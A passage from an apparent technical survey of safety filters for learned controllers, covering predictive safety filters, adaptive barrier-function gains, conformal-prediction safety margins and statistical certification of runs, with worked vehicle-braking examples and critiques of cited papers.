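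The pendulum does not meet the theorem's premises everywhere, though. When it is momentarily at rest, $\dot h$ is zero whatever the torque. The upright position lies on the boundary, and when the pendulum is at rest there, no torque can produce the required 0.5. The true error in $\dot h$ is also zero at that point, so the filter's allowance for error is unnecessary there. A bound that varied with the state would avoid this conflict.

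## Boundaries recomputed or retuned during operation

A safety filter can check at each step whether the machine has a safe way to continue from its current state, without computing or storing the whole safe region. The estimated region is then the set of states that would pass this check, and its boundary moves whenever the program changes the model, the constraints or a gain that the check uses.

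### Planning towards a terminal set

*Predictive safety filters* make this check by planning. In the basic version, which Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, take as their starting point, the filter solves the following problem at each step:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0-k(x)\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_0=x,\ \ x_{i+1}=F(x_i,u_i),\ \ u_i\in U,\ \ x_i\in X,\ \ x_N\in S_f.$$

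$k(x)$ is again the learned controller's proposal, $F$ predicts the state one step ahead, and $X$ is the constraint set. The *terminal set* $S_f$ is a small set of states the designer has already shown to be safe. The filter applies $u_0$, discards the rest of the plan, and plans again from the next measured state.

Suppose each step lasts half a second, a plan has five steps, and the vehicle can brake at up to 2 m/s². The terminal set contains every state in which the vehicle is stopped short of the wall. The vehicle is 6.5 m from the wall, moving at 4 m/s, and the learned controller proposes coasting. One step of coasting takes 2 m and four steps of full braking take another 4 m, so the vehicle would stop half a metre short of the wall, and the filter allows it to coast. At the next step, 4.5 m from the wall, the learned controller proposes coasting again. No valid plan now begins with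 coasting, so the filter brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead.

The filter needs a plan at every step, so a solution at one step must guarantee that one exists at the next. This property is called *recursive feasibility*, and the proof reuses the old plan. Removing the first action, which the vehicle has already carried out, and appending one that keeps the vehicle in the terminal set gives a plan for the next step. Such an action exists because the terminal set is forward invariant. In the example, the shifted plan is four steps of braking and one of standing still. The filter may well find a plan closer to what the learned controller proposes, but the shifted plan proves that the problem has a solution. Repeating the argument covers all future steps.

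The argument compares two consecutive problems. It holds only if the vehicle arrives where the plan predicted and the rest of the first plan is feasible in the second problem. An update between steps can break the second condition. If the estimated braking strength drops to 1.6 m/s² just after the first step, the vehicle is 4.5 m from the wall but needs 5 m to stop. The shifted plan requires harder braking than the new limits allow, and no other plan works either. If a sensor instead detects the wall 1 m closer than expected, the shifted plan ends half a metre beyond it. A new model can also invalidate the plan while the constraints stay the same, because the same actions then lead to different predicted states. Another feasible plan may exist, but the proof no longer guarantees one.

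The filter can lose feasibility when the vehicle is in no danger. Five steps of braking at 2 m/s² remove 5 m/s, so a vehicle travelling at 4.5 m/s can stop within a five-step plan. After the update lowers the braking limit to 1.6 m/s², five steps remove only 4 m/s. The filter then has no solution even if the wall is 100 m away, because no five-step plan ends at a standstill. A longer plan would fix this but require more computation.

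Robust versions of the filter tighten the constraints so that a shifted plan stays feasible under any disturbance up to a known size. Wabersich and Zeilinger note that they can still become infeasible when a disturbance exceeds that size. An update that widens the disturbance bound also changes the tightening, so the old plan may violate the new constraints before any larger disturbance has occurred. The guarantee also depends on the type of bound. In the overview by Schoellig and colleagues, sets that bound the coefficients of a linear model can support robust constraint satisfaction, whereas Gaussian processes are mainly used to satisfy constraints with a stated probability.

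### Steering back when no plan exists

One remedy is to allow violations and penalise them. For each planned state, the program adds a slack variable, the amount by which that state may break its constraint, and minimises the total slack. The problem then always has a solution, but the vehicle may never return to states from which a plan without violations exists. Suppose the best plan breaks a constraint by 30 cm three steps from now. At the next step, continuing that plan would bring the violation one step closer and leave the total slack unchanged. The program could instead pick a different plan with the same total and the violation still three steps away, and it could repeat this at every step.

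Wabersich and Zeilinger change the softened problem so that the total must fall. Let $c(x)\le 0$ describe the constraint set. Their *predictive control barrier function* is

$$h_{\mathrm{PB}}(x)=\min_{u_i,\,\xi_i}\ w\,\xi_N+\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\|\xi_i\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x_i)\le-\Delta_i+\xi_i,\ \ h_f(x_N)\le\xi_N,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0,$$

with the same model and actuator limits as before. It is zero when a plan needs no slack and positive otherwise, so its sign convention differs from that of $h$ in earlier sections.

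The margins $\Delta_i$ start at zero and grow along the plan, so the constraints are stricter for later states. When the program shifts the plan by one step, each state moves to a slightly looser constraint and needs less slack. In the paper's first example, the constraints keep two state variables between −1 and 1, and $\Delta_i$ grows by 0.005 per step, so both variables must stay within 0.905 of zero in the last of the 20 constrained states.

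These margins don't help if the plan is too short to reach the terminal set. To handle that case, $h_f$ is a barrier function defined on a larger region around the terminal set, where some permitted action always reduces it. The weight $w$ must be large enough for this reduction to outweigh any new violation at the end of the shifted plan.

The filter first computes the smallest slacks. It then searches the plans that use no more than those slacks for the one closest to the learned controller's proposal. The slack computation depends only on the current state, so it can run while the learned controller is computing its proposal. If all the slacks are zero, the result is an ordinary predictive filter with slightly tightened constraints.

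The theorem guarantees that, from any state in a bounded region around the feasible set, the system converges to states from which a plan without violations exists. The actuator limits remain hard constraints throughout. However, the theorem does not bound the convergence time, and the system may violate its other constraints on the way, with the violation growing at first. For example, a car that is outside its lane and pointing further outwards drifts further out before it turns back. Even then, $h_{\mathrm{PB}}$ can fall at every step because it accounts for the whole plan. This guarantee is acceptable for a lane edge or a clearance margin, but not for a wall.

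Convergence also requires that no further disturbances occur. The theorem therefore applies to a single update followed by a quiet period, provided that the new model is right and the state lies in the region of recovery under that model. It doesn't cover repeated disturbances before recovery, which may occur when a program revises its model ten times a second.

In a second simulation, a car travelling at about 5 m/s was meant to stay within 2 m of a centre line and keep its heading within 45° of it. The filter planned 2.5 s ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger started the car at extreme points of the region of recovery, and it returned to the feasible set every time. The model was exact and nothing disturbed the car after the start, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it under repeated updates.

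### What retuning α changes

A CBF filter avoids planning, but an engineer has to choose $\alpha$. If the barrier function does not account for actuator limits, the gain in $\alpha$ determines both where the machine may go and whether the filter has a solution.

Take plain distance to the wall, $h=d$, with the two-stage high-order condition. The first stage requires $s\le\gamma_1 d$, which is a speed limit that falls as the wall gets closer. The second stage keeps the vehicle under that limit by requiring it to brake at

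$$(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)\,s-\gamma_1\gamma_2\,d$$

or harder. At a given speed, the requirement is greatest when the vehicle is exactly at the limit, where it equals $\gamma_1 s$ whatever the value of $\gamma_2$. For a vehicle that can brake at 2 m/s²:

| $\gamma_1$ (per second) | Distance at which 4 m/s is the limit | Braking required there | Shortest time from 8 m to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 m | 1 m/s² | 8.3 s |
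| 0.5 | 8 m | 2 m/s² | 4.2 s |
| 1 | 4 m | 4 m/s², more than the brakes can give | none guaranteed |

The cautious value limits the vehicle to 2.5 cm/s when it is ten centimetres from the wall, and a robot that has to pass close to several obstacles can nearly stop. With the aggressive value, the vehicle reaches a state where full braking is just enough to stop it in time, but the filter requires twice that braking and so has no solution.

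The best gain depends on the vehicle's speed. The brakes can meet the condition as long as $\gamma_1\le a/s$, so a gain of 1 is too high at 4 m/s but fine at 2 m/s. A program could therefore raise the gain as the vehicle slows. Lowering it again is risky, even though a lower gain is more cautious, because the change can immediately put the vehicle outside the estimated region. For example, at 2 m/s and 2 m from the wall, the vehicle satisfies the speed limit for a gain of 1, but a gain of 0.5 would allow only 1 m/s.

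Some filters let the optimisation choose the gain together with the action. This can restore feasibility inside the region, but on the boundary $\alpha(h)$ is zero, so a larger gain has no effect. Other designs train a neural network to output the gain directly. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, object that such a network can be overconfident in situations unlike its training data, and that the filter then uses a bad gain unchecked.

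### Screening gains before using them

Online Adaptive CBF uses the network to evaluate gains instead of proposing them. A gain is *locally validated* if the current state lies inside the region that gain defines and the filter, with the gain held fixed, would keep the predicted trajectory inside that region for the next $T$ seconds. The program looks for a new validated gain before the $T$ seconds are over. If it always finds one, the validated periods cover the whole operation, and the machine stays safe as long as the predictions are right.

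At each update, the program samples gains near the current one and discards those whose region doesn't contain the current state. Simulating the future for every remaining gain would take too long, so three neural networks estimate the outcome. Each network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for a risk score. The score is at or below a threshold $\bar\phi$ only if the barrier condition holds throughout the predicted period.

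A gain then has to pass two tests:

- The networks must roughly agree. Strong disagreement suggests that the situation is unlike the training data.
- The average of the worst 5% of predicted risk scores must not exceed $\bar\phi$. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this means $\mu+2.06\,\sigma\le\bar\phi$. The most pessimistic of the three networks has to meet this condition.

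Among the gains that pass, the program picks the one with the least predicted time spent moving slowly towards the goal.

Kim and colleagues set the threshold for disagreement from 200,000 simulated trajectories per machine, so that at least 95% of trajectories from familiar conditions stay below it. This limits false alarms but does not limit how many unfamiliar situations the test misses, and a test that accepted everything would satisfy the same theorem. The second test is also only as good as the networks' estimates of their uncertainty, because the safety argument assumes real validation and the networks only predict it.

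Validating a gain only for the next $T$ seconds has another weakness, because the gain may lead to a state where no gain works. The predictive filter avoids this with its terminal set. Suppose both gains in the two-stage condition are 1, and the vehicle is 17 m from the wall at 8 m/s and needs 16 m to stop. If the learned controller keeps proposing to coast, the vehicle leaves the true region after 0.13 s, because the filter does not yet require full braking. The barrier condition still has a solution until 0.48 s. A check that covers the next 0.3 s therefore passes the gain until 0.18 s, when the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

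Kim and colleagues reduce this risk during training. They simulate long enough for the robot to reach its goal if it can, and place the goal in a neighbourhood where a known controller can keep the robot safe. Runs that end in a collision or an infeasible problem receive a large risk score. The networks therefore learn to favour gains that keep working, but the method does not require a terminal set during operation.

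The published algorithm doesn't specify what to do if no gain passes validation. It selects the best gain from the approved set, which in this case is empty. Keeping the previous gain is reasonable until its validated period ends. Switching to a cautious default may not work, because the current state may lie outside the default's region, as with the vehicle 2 m from the wall. An engineer would need to prepare a separate fallback, such as a braking manoeuvre, and show that it still works from the states where validation can fail.

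The experiments cover five simulated machines: a wheeled robot, a drone confined to a vertical plane, a drone free to move in three dimensions, a car, and a winged drone that takes off vertically. The controllers act every 0.05 s under tight limits, such as 0.5 m/s² of acceleration for the wheeled robot. The first four machines were tested in randomised trials with different numbers and layouts of obstacles from the training data, while the winged drone served as a case study. A trial counts as a safety failure if the robot hits an obstacle or the filter's optimisation has no solution.

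Kim and colleagues report that the method is less cautious than fixed gains while keeping collisions and infeasibility rare. It also failed less often than aggressive fixed gains, filters that optimise the gain online, and BarrierNet, a learned controller with a CBF filter as its last layer. The comparison with BarrierNet doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptation because the filters also differed. Except on the car, Online Adaptive CBF ran with a filter that plans several steps ahead, while BarrierNet's filter covers only the current moment. The comparison with fixed gains is cleaner because both used the planning filter. Average travel times are also hard to compare because they include only successful trials, so a controller that fails in the hard layouts is timed on the easy ones.

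### Simulating one policy at runtime

Planning searches over many possible futures. A cheaper option is to simulate a single one. Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safety on the Fly*, fix a *design policy*, such as full braking, and simulate it from the current state for $T$ seconds. The smallest clearance along the way serves as the barrier function:

$$h_T(x)=\inf_{0\le t<T} l(x^\pi_t),$$

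where $l$ is the clearance and $x^\pi_t$ the state after $t$ seconds under the policy $\pi$. (They use the opposite sign.) This is the evasive-manoeuvre recipe from the 2019 paper by Ames and colleagues, carried out while the machine runs. When the braking estimate changes, the program simulates with the new value and needs no retraining.

The method needs no terminal set, but its simulation must be long enough. Knoedler and colleagues prove that $h_T$ is a valid CBF if, from every state in the region, the smallest clearance occurs before a fixed time shorter than $T$. For example, full braking from 4 m/s takes 2 s and 4 m, so a one-second simulation covers only the first 3 m and overstates the remaining clearance by 1 m. If the model is right, a vehicle with $h_T\ge 0$ that follows the design policy exactly is still safe for the simulated second.

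The filter's quadratic program also needs the gradient of $h_T$, and simulating in discrete time steps can cause a large error in it. Suppose the design policy holds an acceleration of −2 m/s² even after the vehicle has stopped, and the simulation uses half-second steps. At 4.4 m/s, the vehicle gets closest to the wall after 2.2 s, but the nearest simulated moment is 2 s. On the boundary, the filter then requires 2.2 m/s² of braking, which is more than the vehicle can produce. At 4.6 m/s, the nearest simulated moment is 2.5 s and the filter requires only 1.84 m/s², which is too little. Knoedler and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the simulated clearances and take its minimum, which removes most of this error.

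This approach requires much less computation than a predictive filter. It runs one simulation and solves a small quadratic program online, whereas the computation needed for a predictive filter's planning problem typically grows with the cube of the plan's length. However, the design policy limits the size of the region. For example, if the policy can only brake, the region excludes states from which only swerving would keep the system safe.

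Knoedler and colleagues also developed a robust version that simulates the policy under sampled disturbances and uses the worst result. On a real quadcopter, where they treated model errors as disturbances, the robust version avoided collisions better than the one without disturbances. The samples may miss the worst disturbance, so the computed clearance can still be too large.

Simulating a policy combines naturally with parameter estimation. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) combines the two for a simulated drone about 59% heavier than its model. A filter that used the model without correcting it intervened too late, and the drone broke its altitude limit. The adaptive filter simulated the backup manoeuvre with estimated parameters and kept an extra margin for the remaining error. As the estimates converged, the margin shrank and the estimated safe region grew towards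 the largest one that this manoeuvre allows. The drone stayed safe within its actuator limits. This is a single simulated scenario, but it tests adaptation with both a wrong model and limited inputs.

### Retuning for position error

The margin that Daş and colleagues retune for position error acts on the barrier condition as well. They add

$$r_1\|L_g h\|+r_2^2\|L_g h\|^2$$

to the rate that the condition requires, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two adjustable parameters. For the stopping-distance function, the filter then demands braking at $a+r_1+r_2^2 s/a$ on the boundary, always more than the brakes can give. The margin needs reserve braking. With $r_1=0.2$ and $r_2^2=0.05$, a region drawn for 1.6 m/s² requires 1.93 m/s² at 4 m/s, which a vehicle with 2 m/s² can deliver.

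Tuning takes computing time because each trial pair of parameters requires solving the filter's quadratic program at every sampled position. Daş and colleagues therefore merge all obstacles into one barrier function by solving Poisson's equation over the free space, which leaves two parameters to tune in total instead of two for each obstacle. They also suggest saving time with a closed-form solution to the quadratic program, but that solution applies only when there are no actuator limits.

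### When the learned controller offers several manoeuvres

A filter can also stall because it follows only one of the learned controller's proposed trajectories. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) consider a policy that offers several trajectories with different weights, such as one for each free parking space. At each step, their filter solves a single optimisation to look for a feasible trajectory that is likely under the weighted mixture of all of them. If a wall blocks the preferred space, the solution can move to another space without an explicit switching rule.

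The tests covered 100 simulated parking scenarios, half with a wall in front of the preferred spaces. With a 2 s plan, the car reached a space in 99 scenarios, stalled near an obstacle in the other, and never collided. With a 1 s plan, it succeeded in 98. A filter that followed only the most heavily weighted trajectory, also with a 2 s plan, succeeded in all 50 scenarios without a wall and in none of the 50 with one.

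The optimisation has no terminal set, and the theorem on choosing between manoeuvres assumes that a feasible trajectory exists. This does no harm in these simulations because the model car reaches any commanded speed, including zero, within 0.1 s, so it travels at most 0.3 m before it stops. With fixed obstacles, a plan of two or more steps therefore guarantees that the next problem has a solution, which is to follow the old plan for one more step and then stand still. A real car would take longer to stop, so it would need a terminal set or a plan long enough to include a full stop.

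## Boundaries set from recent prediction errors

The schemes described so far specify the uncertainty in advance, as a formula with unknown constants, a probability distribution over functions or a disturbance bound. In *conformal prediction*, a program instead records the errors in its past predictions, ranks them by size and uses one of the largest as a safety margin. The boundary moves whenever new errors change the margin.

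### From ranked errors to a margin

Suppose a program predicts that the vehicle needs 4 m to stop from 4 m/s. It has recorded 19 earlier stops from that speed, and the worst took 30 cm more than predicted. If the next stop is like the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the 20 errors. The chance that it exceeds all 19 earlier errors is therefore 1 in 20, so reserving 4.3 m is enough with a probability of at least 95%.

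In general, the program has $n$ past errors and a permitted *miss rate* $\alpha$ (unrelated to the function $\alpha$ in the barrier condition). A *miss* is a new error larger than the margin, and *coverage* is the probability of no miss. The margin is the $k$-th smallest error, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 99 recorded stops and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest. With fewer than 19 stops, $k$ exceeds $n$ and the guarantee holds only with an infinite margin.

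The result holds for any prediction model, including a neural network, and for any distribution of errors, provided the errors are *exchangeable*. This means that all orderings of the past errors and the new one are equally probable. Errors drawn independently from one fixed distribution are exchangeable.

The 95% is an average over all the batches of 19 stops that the program might have recorded. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) also gives the distribution of the coverage for a single batch, which implies that one batch of 19 stops in 20 produces a margin that covers less than about 85% of future stops. More data brings the coverage closer to 95%.

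Feedback control breaks exchangeability. The action at one step determines the state at the next, so one large error makes another more likely. The margin also affects the errors, because a filter with a larger margin brakes earlier and takes the vehicle through states that the recorded stops may not include. Hsu and Tsukamoto mention a weighted version, which gives more weight to data that resemble the current situation. Its guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how far the distributions differ, which an engineer rarely knows.

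### Adjusting the level after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the premise and correct the miss rate by feedback. Their method, *adaptive conformal inference* (ACI), replaces the fixed $\alpha$ in the ranking by a level $\alpha_t$, which follows

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With a target of 0.05 and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and so widens the margin. Each step without a miss raises the level by 0.0005, so one miss cancels 19 hits.

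The guarantee follows from two facts. First, $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Below zero the margin is infinite, no miss can occur, and the level rises again. Above one every step counts as a miss, and the level falls. Second, adding up all the updates gives $\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\sum_t(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$. Rearranged, this yields

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

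for any sequence of data whatsoever. With target and starting level 0.05, $\gamma = 0.01$ and 1,000 steps, the right-hand side is 0.096. The bound therefore permits a miss rate of 14.6%, almost three times the target.

The proof supports a tighter limit on misses than the published bound, because the bound's large term $1-\alpha_1$ covers the harmless case of too few misses. Since $\alpha_t$ never drops below $-\gamma$, the miss rate exceeds the target by at most $(\alpha_1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$. In the example, this limit is 0.006, which allows at most 56 misses in 1,000 steps.

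Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on forecasts of stock volatility. Coverage over windows of 500 trading days stayed near the 90% target, even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when coverage with a fixed level did not. They used a step size of $\gamma = 0.005$ and warn that a large one can make the margins swing between too small and too large.

The drawback of holding the average this close to its target is that the margin keeps moving even when conditions are constant. Suppose the margin were fixed at the value that exactly 5% of errors exceed. In 100,000 steps there would be 5,000 misses on average, give or take about 70 by chance. ACI allows at most 5,006, so it has to widen the margin after an unlucky stretch and narrow it after a lucky one.

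Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that some such cost is unavoidable. They consider methods that keep the miss rate within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of its target on every data sequence. For each method they count the steps on which it and an ideal margin disagree about whether there was a miss. In the worst case over distributions, this number grows at least as fast as

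$$T^{\max(1/2,\,\beta)}.$$

Learning the distribution already causes on the order of $\sqrt T$ disagreements, so a requirement with $\beta \le 1/2$ doesn't worsen the rate. ACI with a constant step size has $\beta = 1$, and under that requirement disagreements make up a fixed share of all steps. Shrinking the step size over time reduces the fluctuation but weakens the long-run guarantee. Gui and colleagues achieve the best possible rate by using the ordinary conformal margin and overriding it only when the count of misses would otherwise leave the permitted range.

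### When the misses occur

The guarantee on the average miss rate doesn't limit when misses occur. Suppose a vehicle with the same settings, updating every 0.05 s, drives for 944 steps on a road that gets steadily smoother. If there are no misses, $\alpha_t$ rises to 0.522 and the margin drops from the 95th percentile of past errors to below the median. If the road then turns rough and the errors keep growing, 55 misses in a row can follow before the margin becomes infinite. The margin is too small for those 2.75 s, during which the vehicle travels 11 m at 4 m/s. The miss rate over the first 1,000 steps is still 5.5%, which is within the guarantee.

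Reserving too little braking distance is harmless when the vehicle is far from the wall. But if the vehicle reserves 4.3 m, starts braking at exactly that distance and needs 4.4 m to stop, it hits the wall. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) counts both errors equally, and it widens the margin only after they occur.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a later version of ACI with bounds on short-term coverage. A similar bound for the original method required a known shift size, data generated by a hidden Markov model, and a prediction model that was never refit. The 2022 paper treats all three conditions as unrealistic. Its own bound does not need them, but it bounds coverage only if coverage varies smoothly with the level. Neither version of ACI rules out a miss at a particular step.

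Standard adaptive conformal inference (ACI) counts all misses equally, which Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call "severity-blindness" in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*. In their version, a miss that coincides with a constraint violation counts for more than 1, in proportion to the depth of the violation. In one simulated period after the dynamics changed, standard ACI had ten violations and the cost-aware version had one.

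Their results on MountainCar, a benchmark in which a weak car has to climb a hill, suggest a simpler remedy. Lower is better in the last three columns:

| Method | Target miss rate | Steps in violation | Average violation cost (× 10⁻²) | Task cost as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACI | 10% | 5.98% | 0.376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware ACI | 10% | 1.53% | 0.079 | −1.91 |
| Standard ACI | 1% | 0.89% | 0.023 | −1.94 |

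At the same target, the cost-aware version is much safer than standard ACI. But standard ACI with a 1% target does better on all three measures than the cost-aware version with a 10% target, so on this benchmark an engineer could get a similar benefit by giving standard ACI a stricter target.

### From coverage to forward invariance

In *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a margin from adaptive conformal inference (ACI) inside a discrete-time barrier condition and claim safety with high probability. However, their proposition uses the one-sided form of the ACI bound and bounds only the average coverage over all steps.

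In simulation, a mobile robot and a drone confined to a vertical plane completed all 100 runs safely under each of three kinds of noise. Without the margin, the robot failed every run and the drone succeeded in 40% to 45%. The noise described as time-varying is drawn at each step from one of two fixed distributions, chosen at random, so successive samples are independent draws from a single mixture and the experiment doesn't test a change in conditions. The mobile robot is also a weak test for a safety filter because it is driftless.

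Coverage implies forward invariance only with further premises. Besides a start inside the region, it takes the following:

- The margin must cover the error in the barrier condition itself, so that a covered error and a satisfied tightened condition together imply the true condition.
- The margin must hold at every moment of the run.
- At every state the system reaches, some action within the actuator limits must satisfy the tightened condition.

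ACI makes the last premise harder to meet because widening the margin shrinks the estimated region suddenly, which can leave the vehicle outside it. When the margin becomes infinite, no action satisfies the condition. Wu and colleagues cap the margin at the largest possible error and assume that some action always satisfies the condition, relying on a fallback such as emergency braking. This fallback is not available to a vehicle that is already too close to an obstacle to stop.

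Hsu and Tsukamoto secure coverage at every moment by scoring whole runs. If $f$ is now the true equation of motion and $\hat f$ the learned one, the score of run $i$ is its worst model error:

$$S_i = \sup_{t\in[0,T]} \left\|f(x_t,u_t) - \hat f(x_t,u_t)\right\|.$$

The conformal margin $q$ of these scores then tightens the barrier condition to

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\hat f(x,u) - \left\|\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right\| q \ge -c\,h(x),$$

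with a positive constant $c$. If the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones and an action always meets this condition, the system stays in the region for the whole $T$ seconds with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

Scoring each run as a whole requires only 19 recorded runs for a 95% guarantee. Splitting the 5% evenly over 1,000 steps allows a miss probability of only 0.005% at each step, which requires at least 19,999 exchangeable errors. However, scoring whole runs makes the filter guard against the worst moment of a run all the time, and the guarantee ends after $T$ seconds.

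Exchangeability between runs is easier to justify than exchangeability between steps, but feedback can break it too. The filter's actions depend on $q$, so the new run may follow a different distribution from that of the runs that produced $q$. The theorem allows the controllers to differ between runs but assumes that the scores stay exchangeable.

### Adaptive Conformal Filtering

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies ACI to a learned version of the safety value from reachability analysis. One network compresses camera images into a state $y$. A second network, $Q_\theta(y,u)$, predicts the safety value that follows from action $u$. $V_\theta(y)$ is its prediction for the best action, which the *learned safe policy* picks. The filter determines when control passes from the task controller to this policy.

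An ordinary filter switches when the predicted value drops below a fixed threshold $\varepsilon$. *Adaptive Conformal Filtering* (ACoFi) moves the threshold according to recent errors. At each step it does the following:

1. It observes the next state and computes an updated value for the last action, $R_t = (1-\rho)\,l_t + \rho\min\{l_t, V_\theta(y_{t+1})\}$. Here $l_t$ is the clearance at time $t$, and $\rho = 0.98$ discounts the future.
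2. It scores the prediction by how much it overstated safety, $S_t = \max\{Q_\theta(y_t,u_t) - R_t,\,0\}$.
3. It updates the level $\alpha_t$ by the ACI rule and takes the corresponding quantile of all past scores as the margin $q$.
4. It accepts the task controller's action only if the predicted value is at least $q + \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,l$, with $l$ the current clearance. Otherwise the learned safe policy acts.

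For example, let the clearance be 1, $\varepsilon$ be 0.1 and the predicted value of the task action be 0.5. With a margin of 0.3, the threshold is 0.418, so the task controller keeps control. If a miss raises the margin to 0.45, the threshold becomes 0.568, so the safe policy takes over.

When too many misses push $\alpha_t$ below $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of stored scores, the margin becomes infinite and the filter rejects every task action. A step with an infinite margin cannot be a miss, so $\alpha_t$ then rises until the margin is finite again. The filter still has an action to take during this period because it switches to another policy instead of solving an optimisation problem.

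The theorem inherits the ACI bound, so in the long run task actions take the learned value below $\varepsilon$ on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of steps. The main experiments on a simulated car use $\alpha = 0.2$, which permits this on one step in five. Huriot and colleagues call the bound a soft guarantee and do not claim that the learned safe policy is safe.

The guarantee also concerns $V_\theta$, not the true safety value, and the score can miss a consistent error. If the network overstates every value by 1, both $Q_\theta$ and the $V_\theta$ inside $R_t$ are too high. While $V_\theta$ is the smaller term in the minimum, these errors almost cancel, adding only 0.02 to the difference between prediction and update. The full error appears only once the clearance becomes the smaller term, which may be late.

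In the first experiment, a simulated car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. Huriot and colleagues trained the networks at constant speed with exact steering, then added random disturbances to one or both. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, on which the learned value violated the 0.1 threshold:

| Conditions | Task controller alone | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
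|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Disturbed speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Disturbed steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

In all 16 runs per setting, every car reached its goal all five times. ACoFi used the safe policy for 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed threshold.

The second experiment was a harder driving task from Safety Gymnasium, a public benchmark suite, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps. The learned value indicated an unsafe state on 287 steps per run with the task controller alone, 140 with the fixed threshold, and 36 with ACoFi at $\alpha = 0.2$. Both filters cut the goals reached from 5.9 to about 1.2. At $\alpha = 0.1$, ACoFi reduced the unsafe steps to 20 and the goals to 0.8.

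These counts come from the same learned value that the filter uses, so they aren't counts of collisions. Huriot and colleagues chose the fixed threshold that best balanced safety and progress, and did not report results for stricter ones. Some of ACoFi's advantage may therefore come from a larger average margin, which a higher fixed threshold would also provide.

### Certifying whole runs

An alternative is to choose a switching rule first and then measure how often complete runs stay safe. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) does this for a simulated car that overtakes one vehicle while another approaches.

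They first calibrate the learned value by simulating the learned safe policy from each of 10,000 states and recording how much the network overstated the resulting safety. They use a conformal quantile of these errors as a fixed margin. They admit that exchangeability may fail because the margin affects when the filter switches, and therefore which states the car visits.

Tabbara and colleagues also combine five separately trained networks. The task controller acts if at least one network's value, minus its margin, is positive. Otherwise, the policy of the network with the highest such value takes over. In 50 trials with $\alpha = 0.06$, the task controller alone failed in 46%, the individual networks in 2% to 22%, and the ensemble in 4%. The network that failed in 22% had the largest margin. They suggest that this more cautious margin made the car less safe because it activated the safe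 policy too early, in states unlike those the policy was trained on.

The second phase doesn't depend on whether the calibration was valid. The program runs the finished switching rule from $N$ independent starting states drawn from the deployment distribution and counts the $k$ runs that enter the failure set. Uncertainty about the fraction of safe runs then follows the distribution

$$\mathrm{Beta}(N-k,\ k+1).$$

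If 100 independent runs produce no failures, the safe fraction is above about 97% with 95% confidence. If it were exactly 97%, 100 runs without a failure would happen only 4.8% of the time. The ensemble failed in two of 50 runs, so its safe fraction is above about 88% at the same confidence level. Showing a safe fraction above 99.9% would take roughly 3,000 runs without a failure. Zhou and colleagues report 100 runs without a failure for each setting, which by the same calculation supports a stronger statement about safety than their proposition does.

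The result holds only for runs of the same kind and length, with starting states drawn from the same deployment distribution. A different mix of traffic or a change to the switching rule requires a new set of runs. An adaptive margin can be part of the certified rule if every run starts from the same initial margin and error history. Huriot and colleagues suggest carrying the margin and error history over from one task to the next so that early tasks calibrate later ones, but successive runs are then no longer independent.

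## Reinforcement learning inside a changing region

The designs above leave the learned controller as it is while the boundary moves. In reinforcement learning the controller changes too. The learner applies an action, observes the next state and a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to increase the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r(x_k,u_k)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward and the discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, makes later rewards count less. A learner without a model of the physics has to try actions to find out what they do. In an example by Schoellig and colleagues, a cart learns to swing a pole upright and sometimes picks an action at random, in case it turns out better than the one the current policy prefers. This is harmless in simulation, but a vehicle near a wall may not survive a random burst of acceleration.

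### Penalties, expected costs and filters

Engineers call three different additions to this scheme "safe". The simplest is a penalty in the reward. Suppose a fast route earns 10 points but ends in a collision 1% of the time, while a slow route earns 8 points and never does. With a penalty of 100 per collision, the fast route is still worth 9 points on average, so the learner prefers it. A penalty above 200 would reverse the choice, but it would have to be above 400 if the fast route were half as risky. The penalty changes how much risk the policy accepts but leaves every dangerous action available.

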